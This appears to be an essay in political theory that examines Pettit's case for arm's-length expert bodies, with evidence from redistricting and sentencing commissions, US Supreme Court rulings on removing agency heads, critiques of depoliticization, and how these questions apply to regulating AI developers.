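Several of these are responses to the objection that appointees have interests too. Seidenfeld accepts that officials may prefer a quiet life, seek more power or hope for a job in the industry they regulate. But he thinks critics exaggerate how easily industries capture agencies, and he points out that industries can do so through politicians. During the savings and loan crisis, when many American mortgage lenders failed, troubled lenders could not win over enough career regulators. They had more success with legislators on the committees that controlled the agency's budget.

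An official who sincerely holds an eccentric idea of the public good is harder to deal with. He will consult everyone, give reasons and still be wrong about what the public values. A court could correct the mistake only by deciding for itself what the public values, and judges are further from public opinion than regulators are. Seidenfeld therefore turns back to Congress and the president to restrain officials' private convictions, although he also wants agencies to be distant enough from politicians to resist lobbying. He concedes that the right balance between supervision and distance depends on circumstances, which makes his general preference for agencies less secure.

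### Whether insulated bodies do better

Redistricting is a good test of Pettit's empirical claim because American states redraw their congressional districts every ten years and some have given the job to commissions. McCartan, Ebowe and colleagues (2024), in *Redistricting Reforms Reduce Gerrymandering by Constraining Partisan Actors*, compared the 2010 and 2020 rounds. Almost every state follows a different procedure, so they modelled each procedure as a game in which legislatures, governors, commissions and courts move in turn, and calculated how far one party could tilt the final map. They then compared changes in states that had reformed their procedures with changes in similar states that had not. To allow for where each party's voters live, they measured the real maps against computer-drawn maps that followed each state's rules but ignored party.

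They estimate that replacing a legislature under one party's control with an independent commission brings a state's map about half a seat closer to the neutral baseline. That is a large effect, since gerrymandering (drawing districts to favour a party) usually gains less than one or two seats in a state. But plausible values range from just below zero to about one seat, so there may be no effect. They also estimate that the share of competitive seats would rise from 25 to 38 per cent. Good Authority's *Redistricting commissions draw fairer districts than politicians do* similarly reports that commissions draw competitive congressional districts about ten percentage points more often than partisan legislatures.

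A commission's effect depends heavily on its design. Michigan's draws the map and resolves any deadlock itself, no party can veto the result, and state courts can review it. McCartan and colleagues calculate that Democrats would gain 22 seats on average if every state copied Michigan, because existing maps favour Republicans overall. Copying Ohio or New York, where parties keep more control, would have a much smaller effect. In the 2020 redistricting round, New York's commission failed to agree on a map. The legislature then drew one that Republicans and civil rights groups called a Democratic gerrymander, and the state's highest court struck it down and appointed an outsider to draw a replacement.

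Who appoints a commission's members also matters. SCOCAblog's *California knows how to avoid partisan gerrymandering* found that 70 per cent of maps from commissions with politically appointed members gave one party an advantage, while none of the maps from independent commissions in Arizona, California, Colorado and Michigan did. Its test can miss some gerrymanders, but the contrast suggests that moving a decision to a commission achieves little if the politicians whose interests caused the problem still choose its members.

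These findings support Pettit's claim about self-interest, since all sides have reason to want a map that favours neither party. They give less support to the idea of hands-off control. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, which covers redistricting in all fifty states between 2021 and 2024, finds that commissions did best when they had the final say and courts could review their maps. Legislatures often undermined commissions that could only advise. The University of Chicago Center for Effective Government adds that the effect of commissions is hard to measure and is probably far smaller than the effect of court intervention. If so, fairer maps may be due more to people's ability to challenge them than to the independence of whoever drew them.

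The evidence on sentencing is weaker. Stemen, Rengifo and Wilson (2005), in *Of Fragmentation and Ferment*, surveyed the sentencing and corrections policies that American states introduced between 1975 and 2002 and related them to imprisonment rates. States that combined determinate sentencing with presumptive guidelines had lower imprisonment rates and slower growth in those rates. Determinate sentencing abolishes parole boards' discretion to release prisoners early, and presumptive guidelines are ones that judges must normally follow. In many states a sentencing commission wrote the guidelines.

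This fits Pettit's prediction that a commission would resist pressure for ever harsher sentences, but it does not isolate the effect of commissions, because abolishing parole is a separate reform and the states that adopted both may already have wanted to limit imprisonment. A lower rate of imprisonment also does not prove that a state is following public reasons more closely. Pettit would judge a sentencing policy by weighing all its good and bad effects, including its effect on crime, and some citizens would add that offenders should get the punishment they deserve whatever those effects are.

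### Who decides what to insulate

A party that loses an argument about crime may say that its opponents are exploiting passion and that experts should decide. Its opponents may reply that it is trying to protect an unpopular policy from voters. Pettit's maxim that no one should judge their own cause applies to this dispute too, because politicians have an interest in which decisions are taken away from them.

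Roussin (2013), in *Démocratie contestataire ou contestation de la démocratie*, argues that unelected bodies of this kind may challenge democracy more than they improve it. Some take decisions away from citizens and their representatives in advance, while others review decisions afterwards. She links their appeal to the belief that political questions have correct answers which competent people can find. On that view, conflicts of interests or principles look like misunderstandings that better information could clear up. She does not object to contestation by opposition parties, the press or social movements, and she thinks tighter democratic control could make the unelected bodies more acceptable. Nadia Urbinati's criticism of Pettit goes further and concerns who gains power from depoliticization.

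Pettit can partly answer this with his point that people who disagree about an outcome may still agree on a procedure. That is plausible for electoral boundaries, since no party knows whether it will hold power when the next map is drawn. It is less plausible for sentencing, where the commission would have to weigh prisoners' suffering against victims', and even less so for prostitution. The case for insulation is therefore strongest where all sides can agree in advance on the standards the body should apply.

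Voters can also make this choice themselves. Californians created their redistricting commission through a series of ballot measures, and Michigan's voters set up theirs by amending the state constitution in 2018. A commission created by voters has better democratic credentials than one created by the politicians it is supposed to restrain, but voters can reverse their choice. In November 2025 Californians approved Proposition 50, which replaced their commission's congressional map until 2030 with one that favours Democrats. They were responding to Texas Republicans, who had redrawn their state's map for their own benefit. Supporters of Proposition 50 could argue that fair maps in one state made the national result less fair if other states did not follow.

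### How far AI policy resembles Pettit's cases

Olson's logic applies fairly directly to AI. A few companies bear most of the cost of restricting advanced systems, while the restriction protects many people who each face a small or uncertain risk. The companies therefore have more reason to lobby. In Pettit's airport example the organised minority blocks something useful, whereas here it might block a safeguard. Politicians also have electoral reasons to delay restrictions, since the costs are immediate and preventing a disaster wins few votes. After an accident, public anger could push policy the other way, perhaps towards a ban on harmless uses, although the anger might also be justified if officials had ignored the danger.

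An AI board compares much less favourably with boundary commissions. Those commissions apply guidelines that every party accepted beforehand, and outsiders can check a map against thousands of alternatives. There is no such agreement on how much risk justifies stopping a training run. Sentencing commissions can study decades of records on crime and punishment, but a board judging a new AI system might have to act on a forecast of harm that nobody has yet observed. It would also need members who understand the most advanced systems, and many such people work, or hope to work, for the companies that build them. SCOCAblog's figures on political appointees are a warning about what can happen when members have ties to those with a stake in the outcome.

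AI policy also crosses borders, so California's experience is relevant. A national board that restrained its own country's developers would face pressure to relent if developers elsewhere carried on. An international authority could reduce that pressure by binding developers everywhere, but then no parliament would have the hands-off control that Pettit relies on.

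## Whether expert regulators dominate the people they protect

Pettit recommends arm's-length bodies as a protection against politicians, but a body strong enough to restrain politicians may also be able to dominate everyone else. A regulator can fine a shop, ban a product or refuse a licence. Critics say that statutes leave much of this to the regulator's discretion, and that the people it regulates cannot remove the regulator. They conclude that regulators have uncontrolled power over people and so dominate them.

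A regulated company is likely to object that the regulator did too much, while the people the regulator protects, such as customers and neighbours, are more likely to object that it did too little. Both groups may depend on an official's unchecked will, but a safeguard that helps one may do nothing for the other.

### Discretion, removal and control

Much in American law supports the claim about discretion. Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices and left it to decide what counts as unfair. According to the Supreme Court opinions in *Slaughter*, the commission administers about 80 statutes, writes binding rules, decides some cases itself and takes others to court, where it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025. Congress had passed no law against noncompete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to work for a rival,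 but in 2024 the commission tried to ban nearly all of them.

Some expert bodies have far less discretion, such as an electoral commission with strict guidelines. A regulator can also reduce its own discretion by publishing detailed rules and following them. But if it could drop those rules whenever it liked, people would still depend on its will.

The claim about removal is true but proves less than critics suppose. In her dissent in *Slaughter*, Justice Sotomayor pointed out that presidents could also influence the Federal Trade Commission by naming its chair, using the budget process to affect its policies, and dismissing commissioners for neglect or malfeasance. Its priorities shifted under Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden, none of whom needed a general power of dismissal to change them. But these controls belong to the president, and a shopkeeper facing a fine has only a distant share in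 them, through one vote among many millions on dozens of issues at once.

Even if both claims are true, the conclusion follows only if people cannot control an official they cannot remove. Pettit denies this because he thinks people also have control when an independent court can overturn the official's decisions. The argument therefore does not show that every regulator dominates people. It does succeed against a regulator if the other checks on it fail, for example because nobody affected can afford to go to court.

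### Yang's three objections

Yang (2024), in *Taming the Machine*, argues that republicans have a more general problem. They need a large bureaucracy to inspect factories, pay benefits and otherwise protect people from domination. If that bureaucracy also dominates people, the republican project may be intrinsically flawed. Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody", meaning that no individual could be held responsible for what it did. Pettit holds that only agents can dominate, so he rejects the idea that an impersonal system can. Yang accepts Pettit's principle but argues that republicans give too little attention to how a whole system empowers officials.

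Yang makes three objections to the republican account of how people control this bureaucracy.

Republicans rely mainly on legislation to constrain officials, but Yang argues that legislation cannot effectively guide how officials use their power. Under the Federal Trade Commission's mandate, for example, a commissioner who wanted to ban noncompete agreements and one who wanted to leave them alone could both claim to be enforcing the same statute. This objection is strong against anyone who thinks a clear chain of authority from parliament is enough, but weaker against Pettit, who also wants people to be able to contest officials' discretionary decisions.

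Yang argues that treating agencies as insulated bodies undermines non-domination. Insulation is meant to keep out party pressure, but it can also keep out the people subject to the agency's decisions. Pettit could reply that a body may be closed to ministers but open to challengers, as a court is. Whether that is true depends on the details of each body, and when Pettit lists the commissions he proposes, he says little about who could challenge them.

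**Usurpation.** Finally, Yang argues that the republican approach leaves citizens a marginal role in government, which reduces their freedom in another sense. If being free includes taking part in government, people lose freedom whenever officials govern for them, however well others can check those officials. Pettit values participation mainly because it prevents domination, so he could accept some loss of participation. Better appeal procedures would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what freedom is.

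Yang also thinks republicans have too narrow an idea of the virtues officials need, especially officials who deal with the public in person. No tribunal can review every conversation at a benefits office, and a claimant who gets a rude or careless answer may go home without complaining. In cases like this, external checks need some help from officials' own standards. Virtue cannot replace the checks, so this view need not conflict with the republican warning against relying on officials' goodwill.

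### Participation, elections or a people's veto

If courts and statutes do not control regulators well enough, one alternative is for the people affected to take part in regulation itself, as K. Sabeel Rahman proposes in *Democracy against Domination* (2017). Writing after the 2008 financial crisis, he opposes relying on either markets or expert managers to deal with economic power. Drawing on progressive thinkers such as Louis Brandeis and John Dewey, he argues that experts who fine-tune a powerful industry leave the public dependent on their judgment. He prefers agencies in which affected groups have a real share of power, and simple limits on the structure of an industry, such as limits on what a bank may do. Ordinary people can more easily tell whether a bank has broken a simple limit than whether its risk models are sound.

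Rahman's proposal directly addresses the objection that citizens are only petitioners. It also raises the question of who counts as affected and who speaks for them. A group with a seat inside an agency may come to defend the agency's decisions, or may use the seat to block measures that would help people without one.

Richard Bellamy is more sceptical of taking final decisions away from elected politicians. He argues that because people reasonably disagree about the common good, the only fair way to decide is to give everyone an equal vote. A court or commission that imposes its own answer treats its members' opinions as worth more than other people's. Bryan (2021), in *Political parties and republican democracy*, explains that in Bellamy's theory, competition between parties produces decisive elections and, over time, a roughly even balance of power among citizens. The need to build a winning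 coalition also gives parties a reason to appeal to the common good, and party labels help voters who cannot follow every policy.

Bellamy's argument is strongest when a regulator settles a broad question of values, such as how much pollution is acceptable. It is weaker when the regulator decides whether one factory broke the limit, because the factory's owner should not have to win an election to get a fair hearing. Equal votes may also be little comfort to a group that loses every election. Bryan suggests a partial solution, arguing that parties can help people contest decisions as well as choose governments, because their organisation links individuals to the legislature and is open to far more people than an ombudsman or a constitutional court. On this view, a regulator might remain independent but have to answer to opposition politicians in public.

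John McCormick thinks equal votes will not be enough, because elections favour people with money and status. In *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011), he argues that Pettit's elected representatives, judges and expert commissioners mostly come from the elites that republican institutions ought to restrain. His model is the Roman tribunes, who could veto official acts and could not come from the old aristocratic families. He imagines an American version made up of 51 ordinary citizens chosen by lot, with the wealthy and politically powerful excluded. They could veto a small number of government acts and begin impeachments.

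A tribunate might stop a regulator from favouring the rich, but it would have little time for the thousands of routine decisions in which a regulator exercises most of its power. Its members would also have power that other people could not remove. McCormick limits that power by giving them short terms and few vetoes, which makes the tribunate safer but less useful for controlling an agency day by day.

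### The American constitutional version

The US Supreme Court has made a version of the domination objection without using republican theory. *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) concerned an agency that regulates consumer lending and other financial services. The agency had a single director, whom the president could dismiss only for cause. Blake Emerson reports in *Liberty and Democracy Through the Administrative State* (2022) that Chief Justice Roberts thought this arrangement endangered liberty because one independent official could use the state's power against millions of people and businesses. Roberts also called the president "the most democratic and politically accountable official in government". The Court ruled that Congress could not protect the director from dismissal.

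*Seila Law* left the older multi-member commissions alone, but *Slaughter* (2026) did not. The majority in *Slaughter* began with the constitution's grant of executive power to a single president. The president needs officials to help him carry out the laws, and Roberts held that the president can answer for those officials only if he can dismiss them. The delegates who wrote the constitution had considered and rejected an executive council, partly because its members could hide behind one another when something went wrong. James Madison described the result as a "chain of dependence" running from the lowest officials to the president and from the president to the community.

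Roberts relied on a 1789 debate in the first Congress, which he read as accepting that the president could dismiss department heads, and on a 1926 ruling about a postmaster in Portland, Oregon. In the 1935 precedent, the Court had treated the Federal Trade Commission as different because it helped Congress and the courts and did not exercise executive power. Roberts replied that an agency that enforces the law against private parties does exercise executive power, whatever else it does.

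Slaughter proposed that courts should allow Congress to restrict dismissals when it had reasonable grounds. Roberts objected that this would let Congress take most of the government away from the president. He also doubted that independent agencies had ever been independent of politics, since officials who need not fear the president tend to become more dependent on Congress. This last point is a serious problem for Pettit, and Seidenfeld's account of how troubled lenders used legislators in the savings and loan crisis gives the point some support.

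Sotomayor disputed the history, arguing that the Congress of 1789 decided that the president could dismiss officials, but not whether a statute could limit that power. Her dissent also contains an objection that Pettit's followers should recognise. Early Americans feared the "arbitrary authority" that a broad removal power could create, and the nineteenth-century judge Joseph Story warned that it might turn officials into "mere tools and creatures of the president". If the president can dismiss a regulator for displeasing him, the people she regulates may depend on his will.

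Roberts can answer that the president faces election and remains subject to Congress and the courts. But the chain of dependence Roberts describes gives people control only as a large group, and only after long delays. A company that thinks the president ordered an investigation to punish it cannot wait for the next election. In Pettit's terms, Roberts strengthens the people's power as authors but not as editors.

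Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, saw a related danger. Congress had given independent agencies the power to make rules and judge disputes as well as enforce the law, and the president now controls all of these powers. A business that upset the president might survive an investigation by the broadcasting regulator, but could then face a hostile trade rule, a workplace safety case and a prosecution under new financial regulations. An individual without money would have even less chance. Mondaq's *The Post-Slaughter Landscape* (2026) reports that Gorsuch wants the legislative and judicial powers returned to Congress and the courts. That would reduce the danger, but Congress would have to be willing to make many of the detailed decisions it now delegates.

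### What followed for the agencies

The immediate effect was to confirm the dismissals of 2025. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) notes that the dismissals had left the Federal Trade Commission with two members, both Republicans, although Congress designed it as a bipartisan body of five. Sotomayor observed that a president can defeat a rule requiring members from both parties by dismissing the other party's members. Mondaq expects the commission's policies to follow White House preferences more closely and to change more sharply between administrations.

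The ruling also affected the National Labor Relations Board, which hears disputes between employers and workers. Trump had dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the board, and she argued that its members work much like appeal judges and need protection from dismissal so that both sides can trust them. In October 2026 the Court declined to hear her case. This was not a ruling on the merits, but National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* (2026) explains that it left in force an appeals court judgment that Congress cannot restrict the president's power to remove board members. The board has a Republican majority of three to one.

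The Merit Systems Protection Board is a more troubling case for anyone who relies on contestation. It hears complaints from federal employees, including whistleblowers who say that their superiors punished them. National Law Review's *At-Will Agencies, Vulnerable Insiders* (2026) warns that a president could replace members who rule against the government with political loyalists. The risk exists even if no president does this, because a member deciding a whistleblower's case would know that the government, a party to the case, could remove her.

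The ruling's scope is still uncertain. The majority did not decide whether Congress can protect judges of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, from removal, and it accepted that some bodies Congress creates have no executive power. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law specialist, told the ABA Journal she was struck that the majority spoke so broadly of the president's power to remove subordinates without mentioning an exception for civil servants. Other precedents still protect many civil servants.

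### Freedom through regulation

Emerson wrote before *Slaughter*, but his criticism of *Seila Law* applies to both cases. He argues that the conservative justices use the word "liberty" for at least three things:

- the power to make decisions without coercion,
- the ability to plan one's life under clear and stable rules,
- the ability to contest and control the making of those rules.

A regulation may reduce the first kind of liberty and increase the others. A safety standard stops a manufacturer from selling some products, but it also lets every manufacturer know in advance what the law requires, and public consultation gives people a chance to influence it. Emerson therefore thinks that people can experience liberty and practise democracy through the administrative state. He limits this claim to properly structured administrative power, and he accepts that an arrangement can advance one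 kind of liberty while putting another at risk.

Emerson finds the justices' use of "democracy" equally selective. When Congress delegates power to the executive, they stress that elected legislators should make the law. But when Congress limits dismissals, they stress that the president is elected and give little weight to the fact that Congress is too. Emerson thinks this gives unelected judges more power. He would leave the structure of agencies mainly to the people and their elected representatives, and have courts ensure that procedures are fair. A critic could object that representatives sometimes choose structures that suit themselves, but courts have no special knowledge of which structures leave people most free.

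Eric MacGilvray's *Liberal Freedom* (2022) gives a reason to be cautious about both sides. He defends both republican self-government and the value of unregulated choices, and he thinks the two are hard to balance. On that view, delegation can serve republican freedom if it helps people to govern themselves, but public control of the regulator would not justify every rule it makes, because even a democratic and perfectly accountable agency could leave people too little room to make their own choices.

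### Private domination and AI developers

Companies, landlords and employers may also dominate people, and a weak regulator can leave those people with no protection. Pettit calls private domination *dominium* and domination by the state *imperium*, and his theory condemns both. The two are closely connected in the Federal Trade Commission's work. A company that can deceive its customers whenever it likes has some dominating power over them, and the Commission reduces this power by punishing deception. If Congress abolished the Commission because it was too hard to control, customers would be free of the commissioners but more exposed to the companies.

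Having a regulator is not always better than having none. Competition may protect customers who can easily go elsewhere, and private lawsuits may deter deception. A regulator can also make private domination worse by favouring one company over its rivals. Judging a regulator therefore requires comparing the power people would face under it, including the regulator's own, with the power they would face without it.

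Such a comparison should include several kinds of power that AI developers have. A developer can change the terms of use for its model, or withdraw a model that other businesses have built their products around. A business might be at the developer's mercy if it could not switch to another supplier, but this power would matter much less if several suppliers offered similar models. A company with systems far more capable than anyone else's could have a more alarming kind of power, because it might be able to threaten people or governments that could not resist.

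Exposing people to the risk of an accident is different from dominating them. Suppose a developer releases a model that could help criminals attack a hospital's computers. The patients have an excellent reason to want regulation, but the developer does not control their choices merely by putting them in danger. If every dangerous technology counted as domination, the word would be too vague to be useful. Public reasons of safety can justify a regulator here without anyone having to claim that the developer dominates the patients.

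In the halt order example, abolishing the board would let the company decide alone whether to continue the training run. Its managers would answer to shareholders and to existing law, but probably not to most of the people at risk. Creating the board moves some of that power from the company to experts whom those people cannot remove. Whether the people at risk become freer depends on how they and the company can each influence the board.

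Those means should also cover a decision to let the run continue. Emerson cites the legal scholar Daniel Walters, who calls American administrative law "asymmetrical" because it restricts agencies when they act but gives them wide discretion not to enforce the law. An AI regulator under similar rules would have to defend a halt order against the company, while people who thought the run too dangerous might have nobody to complain to. The public could then have almost no control over a regulator whose power over developers was firmly checked.

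### What control would have to include

The critics and defenders of regulators ask for different kinds of control, and some of them would be hard to combine.

| View | What control over a regulator must include |
|---|---|
| Pettit | Published grounds, and an independent forum that can overturn decisions |
| Yang | Constraints on the discretion that statutes leave open, and a meaningful role for citizens |
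| Rahman | A share of power for affected groups, and simple limits on the industry that the public can monitor |
| Bellamy | A final say for politicians whom citizens choose by equal votes in competitive elections |
| McCormick | A power of veto for ordinary citizens that the wealthy cannot take over |
| Roberts, for the Supreme Court | A president who can dismiss the regulator's leaders at will |
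| Emerson | A structure chosen by elected representatives, with clear rules, public participation and fair procedures |

A national regulator could satisfy Pettit, Rahman and Emerson by consulting affected groups, publishing its rules and facing review by an independent court. It could also accept dismissal by a president, as Roberts requires, as long as the president could not dismiss the people who hear challenges to its decisions. An international AI board would have no president above it and no electorate of its own, so it could not meet Roberts's or Bellamy's demands as they stand.

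## The objection that depoliticization serves elites

Pettit wants to take some decisions away from politicians because politicians have a stake in them. His critics reply that politicians can also benefit from giving decisions away. A minister who hands over a decision can keep much of his influence by appointing the experts and writing their instructions. When the decision hurts people, he can say the experts made it. Voters hear that the matter was technical, or that nobody had a real choice. According to these critics, depoliticization hides the politics of a decision, which benefits those who like the existing policy and would rather not defend it.

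### Governing at one remove

The standard example is the Bank of England. In May 1997, a few days after winning a general election, the new Labour government took the power to set interest rates from the chancellor, Britain's finance minister, and gave it to the Bank. Peter Burnham's *New Labour and the Politics of Depoliticisation* (2001) analyses this change and defines depoliticization as a way of governing that places the political character of decisions at one remove. The government kept its influence, because the chancellor still set the inflation target and appointed some members of the committee that voted on rates. But the Bank was now responsible for rate rises that increased mortgage payments.

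Burnham thinks governments do this partly to convince financial markets that they will keep inflation low, and partly to protect themselves from the anger of people who lose out. A binding rule can serve the same purposes. In 1990 Britain joined the Exchange Rate Mechanism, which tied the pound to other European currencies. Ministers could then tell workers that the exchange rate ruled out large pay rises.

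Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller, in *Depoliticisation* (2006), distinguish three tactics. In institutional depoliticization, ministers hand a decision to a body at arm's length. In rule-based depoliticization, they adopt a rule that seems to decide for them, such as a fixed exchange rate or a limit on borrowing. In preference-shaping, politicians persuade the public that they could not have acted otherwise, for instance by saying that global competition forces every country to keep business taxes low. Flinders and Buller add that all three tactics move the politics to a different arena rather than remove it.

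Pettit defends the institutional tactic but has good reason to condemn preference-shaping. A politician who falsely tells voters that there is no alternative interferes with their choice, as Pettit defines interference, and voters can hardly contest a decision if they don't know that anyone made it.

In *Why We Hate Politics* (2007), Colin Hay describes depoliticization as a series of stages. An issue can move from government to public bodies outside it, then into private life, and finally into the realm of fate, where nobody thinks human choice makes any difference. It can also move back through these stages. For example, Parliament might leave household energy use to a regulator, politicians might then tell consumers it was up to them, and people might end up seeing high bills as unavoidable. Making a central bank independent takes only the first of these steps.

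Hay partly blames politicians for the public's contempt for politics, because they adopted the theory that politicians are self-interested and cannot be trusted with important decisions, and voters believed them. Pettit's account of how elections tempt politicians could have the same effect, even if every example in it is accurate.

An international AI board would offer governments similar opportunities. A government might privately support strict rules for the board, then complain in public about unaccountable foreign experts when the board halted a training run at a domestic company. Voters would find it hard to tell which part of the decision their government had supported.

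### Three wider diagnoses

Colin Crouch, Peter Mair and Chantal Mouffe make broader claims about the decline of democratic politics, and only some of these concern expert bodies.

In *Post-Democracy* (2004), Crouch describes countries where elections still change governments, but professional persuaders control public debate and politicians settle much of policy in private with business. A country could abolish all its independent agencies and still fit this description. An agency that had to publish its dealings with companies might even improve on ministers meeting those companies in private.

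Mair's *Ruling the Void* (2013) addresses delegation more directly. Axtmann's *Freedom and political form* (2019) summarises Mair's view that parties have weakened, elections have less practical effect, and voters and politicians have drifted apart. In his account, politicians meanwhile moved policy to unelected bodies and designed the European Union so that they could make policy there without the usual pressures of representative democracy. Mair thought this left an opening for populists, who claim to speak for the true people against a corrupt elite. He also saw Pettit's theory as a symptom of these changes, because it redefines democracy to suit citizens who have lost interest in it.

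A theory can be right even if it is a symptom of decline. If parties no longer represent people well, a right to challenge decisions becomes more valuable. But Pettit also relies on opposition politicians to scrutinise government on behalf of citizens who are not paying attention, so weak parties would damage his version of democracy too.

Mouffe argues, most fully in *On the Political* (2005), that conflict is a permanent part of politics and that every consensus excludes someone. When the main parties agree on the essentials, dissenters have no ordinary way to express their disagreement, and some turn to parties that treat opponents as enemies. One of her examples is Austria, where the two largest parties governed together for years before the far-right Freedom Party won 27 per cent of the vote in 1999. Because the example concerns parties that had become too alike, it counts against an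 expert body only where the body prevents parties from offering a real choice, as a central bank might if no party could propose a different inflation target.

### Urbinati's defence of partisan judgment

Nadia Urbinati's criticism doesn't depend on anyone having bad motives, and Pettit is one of its main targets. In *Unpolitical Democracy* (2010), she accuses theorists like him of using deliberation as an antidote to democratic procedures, turning democracy into a mainly negative power, and replacing political judgment with a kind of judgment modelled on justice. She returned to the subject in *Democracy Disfigured* (2014).

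In that book, Urbinati says that citizens of a representative democracy have two powers. "Will" is the right to vote and the procedures that produce binding decisions, and "opinion" is the arguments people have outside formal institutions. The two should constantly influence each other without merging. She calls a democracy disfigured if it keeps its elections but public opinion no longer functions as it should. Populists disfigure democracy by treating the opinion of one part of the people as that of the whole, and leaders who govern by spectacle do so by turning citizens into an audience. "Unpolitical" theorists try to replace opinion with something closer to truth.

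Urbinati sees Pettit as trying to protect democracy from its own weaknesses. She groups him with the historian Pierre Rosanvallon and with David Estlund, who argues that democratic authority depends partly on a tendency to reach correct decisions. She contrasts all three with the novelist Thomas Mann, who in 1918 attacked democracy for making every value a matter of opinion. She thinks the wish for impartial decisions is itself democratic, because it comes from a desire to end arbitrary power, including that of majorities.

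Her main objection is that these theorists judge politics by the standards of a courtroom. A judge decides whether someone broke an existing rule, and so must not take sides. Legislators decide what the rule should be, and they take sides because people have different interests and values, and often no earlier rule determines whose should prevail.

Urbinati finds this distinction in the work of Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician who showed how large groups can reach correct answers. He used the jury as his model for questions with a true or false answer. But when he drafted a constitution for the French Republic, he assumed that citizens would disagree, and he designed procedures that let them make decisions and revise them later.

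Urbinati argues that democracy entitles people to an equal share in making decisions and the chance to revise them, but not to correct decisions. It protects their freedom to make mistakes. She suggests that anyone outside the democratic process who could rule on whether a decision was right would be the sovereign. She also warns that competence is by nature an unequal standard, so using it to determine who should decide endangers political equality.

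She was writing after an economic crisis in which several European countries replaced elected governments with technocratic ones. She notes that a democracy can adopt spending cuts, but their supporters must first take the time to persuade the public that the cuts are necessary and right. Those who want rapid, expert decisions see this as a weakness. She also thinks technocrats and populists are closer to each other than they appear, since both are impatient with compromise, party competition and majority votes, and each gains from the other's contempt for these practices.

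Much of this objection applies better to Estlund than to Pettit. Pettit does not say that experts can discover the correct policy, and he accepts that public reasons often fail to settle a question.

Urbinati's courtroom objection is more damaging to Pettit's account of where people should take their complaints. Axtmann quotes Pettit as saying that a forum should hear them "away from the tumult of popular discussion" and even away from parliamentary debate. That is sensible when one person has lost a licence, but when the complaint is about how severely a country punishes crime, Pettit's proposal moves an argument about a general rule into a forum suited to individual cases.

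Urbinati faces her own difficulty in disputes about the rules of political competition. Legislators who draw their own districts use a democratic procedure to make themselves harder to remove. This damages the equal political liberty she wants to protect, so her theory gives her a reason to support independent boundary commissions. She already accepts that correct procedures are not enough when the rich can convert wealth into political influence.

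Roussin distinguishes institutions that protect the conditions for democracy, such as equality and the rule of law, from the many newer regulators and expert commissions that exist to improve the efficiency or quality of public decisions. Urbinati's objection is weak against the first group, which includes boundary commissions, but strong against the second, which includes Pettit's proposed commissions on sentencing and prostitution. An AI board that decided how much accident risk the public should accept would also belong to the second group.

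### Whether Pettit leaves the people out

Axtmann argues that Pettit removes the people from democratic theory as "a transformative political actor". He means that Pettit's citizens can check what a government does but do not act together to change their society.

Part of his case is that Pettit takes his idea of freedom from a tradition that feared the poor. Cicero blamed the ignorance of the Athenian masses for reckless wars, and John Milton excluded "the rabble" from the people. After American independence, elected state legislatures passed laws to relieve debtors and taxpayers. This alarmed the framers of the 1787 constitution, who designed a Senate that the people did not directly elect. This history is a good reason to be suspicious, but Pettit can adopt Cicero's view of freedom without sharing his contempt for ordinary citizens.

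Axtmann's more important criticism is about who appoints the officials in Pettit's institutions. Pettit describes some appointed officials as "indicative" representatives, meaning that their decisions indicate what citizens would decide with the same information and expertise. He says that "we" can appoint such officials under tight constraints and with precise instructions. Axtmann asks who "we" are. He cites figures from the economist Joseph Stiglitz showing that campaign fundraising in American judicial elections rose from $83.3 million in the 1990s to $206.9 million in the following decade. The figures show that money can influence who becomes a judge, but they concern elected judges, so they also support Pettit's worries about elections.

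Axtmann's objection is stronger on public spending. Pettit says that voters who want both lower taxes and higher spending are supporting an irrational combination of policies. Axtmann points out that a government can borrow the difference. Borrowing may be unwise, but whether to borrow is an ordinary political question on which parties disagree. Here Pettit himself seems to present a contestable choice as a mistake in reasoning.

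Another of Axtmann's examples is less fair. He quotes an article in which Frank Lovett and Pettit write that empirical study, not abstract principle, should resolve questions such as how heavily to tax the wealthy or whether to pay everyone a basic income. Axtmann adds in brackets that expert bodies would resolve them. Lovett and Pettit do not say this in the passage, and a parliament can also consult empirical studies.

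He also objects to Pettit's tough-luck test because what looks like bad luck often results from unequal power. If a government keeps building prisons in poor districts because people in rich districts resist more effectively, residents of the poor districts may be right to complain even though no official wishes them harm.

Pettit leaves room for collective action, such as protest and changes to the framework of government, but most of the powers he gives citizens between elections let them react to what officials have done. Axtmann contrasts these powers with the demands of the people who occupied squares in Cairo, Madrid, Athens and New York in 2011. Many of them wanted to govern themselves directly, and a better complaints procedure would not have satisfied them.

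### Trust, turnout and populist voting

The critics also predict that if important decisions move to unelected bodies, people will have less reason to vote, will trust politicians less, and will become more willing to support populists.

British turnout shows how hard this is to test. It fell from 71 per cent in 1997 to 59 per cent in 2001, the first general election after the Bank of England became independent. It then rose at each of the next four elections, reaching 69 per cent in 2017, before falling to about 60 per cent in 2024. The Bank set interest rates throughout. Delegation may have had some effect, but comparing dates cannot separate it from the effects of close contests, unpopular leaders and other influences on turnout.

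Distrust may also cause delegation. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse reported a 1998 national survey in which 31 per cent of Americans agreed that government would run better if independent experts made the decisions. They attribute such answers to a belief that politicians serve themselves. If they are right, a country could have both low trust and many expert bodies because voters who distrusted politicians preferred experts.

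The evidence is more worrying when the experts come from abroad. In *Democracy in Crisis?* (2014), Klaus Armingeon and Kai Guthmann used opinion surveys from European Union countries and found that satisfaction with democracy and trust in national parliaments fell sharply between 2007 and 2011. They attributed the fall both to people's views of the national economy and to interference in national decisions by international organisations and financial markets. The countries that faced interference were often also in the deepest economic trouble, so the two causes are hard to separate. The interference also came as conditions for rescue loans during a crisis, which is harsher than ordinary regulation. An AI authority might provoke a similar reaction if it overruled governments during an emergency, but routine inspections of companies might not.

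### Telling open delegation from hidden politics

Defenders of expert bodies can reply that contestation returns these bodies' decisions to political debate. A commission that publishes its reasons and faces challenges, as Pettit wants, may cause more public argument than a minister who decides quietly. Politicians can also still argue about the body itself after delegating to it. In 2022, when British inflation was around 10 per cent, Liz Truss promised in her campaign to become prime minister to review the Bank of England's mandate.

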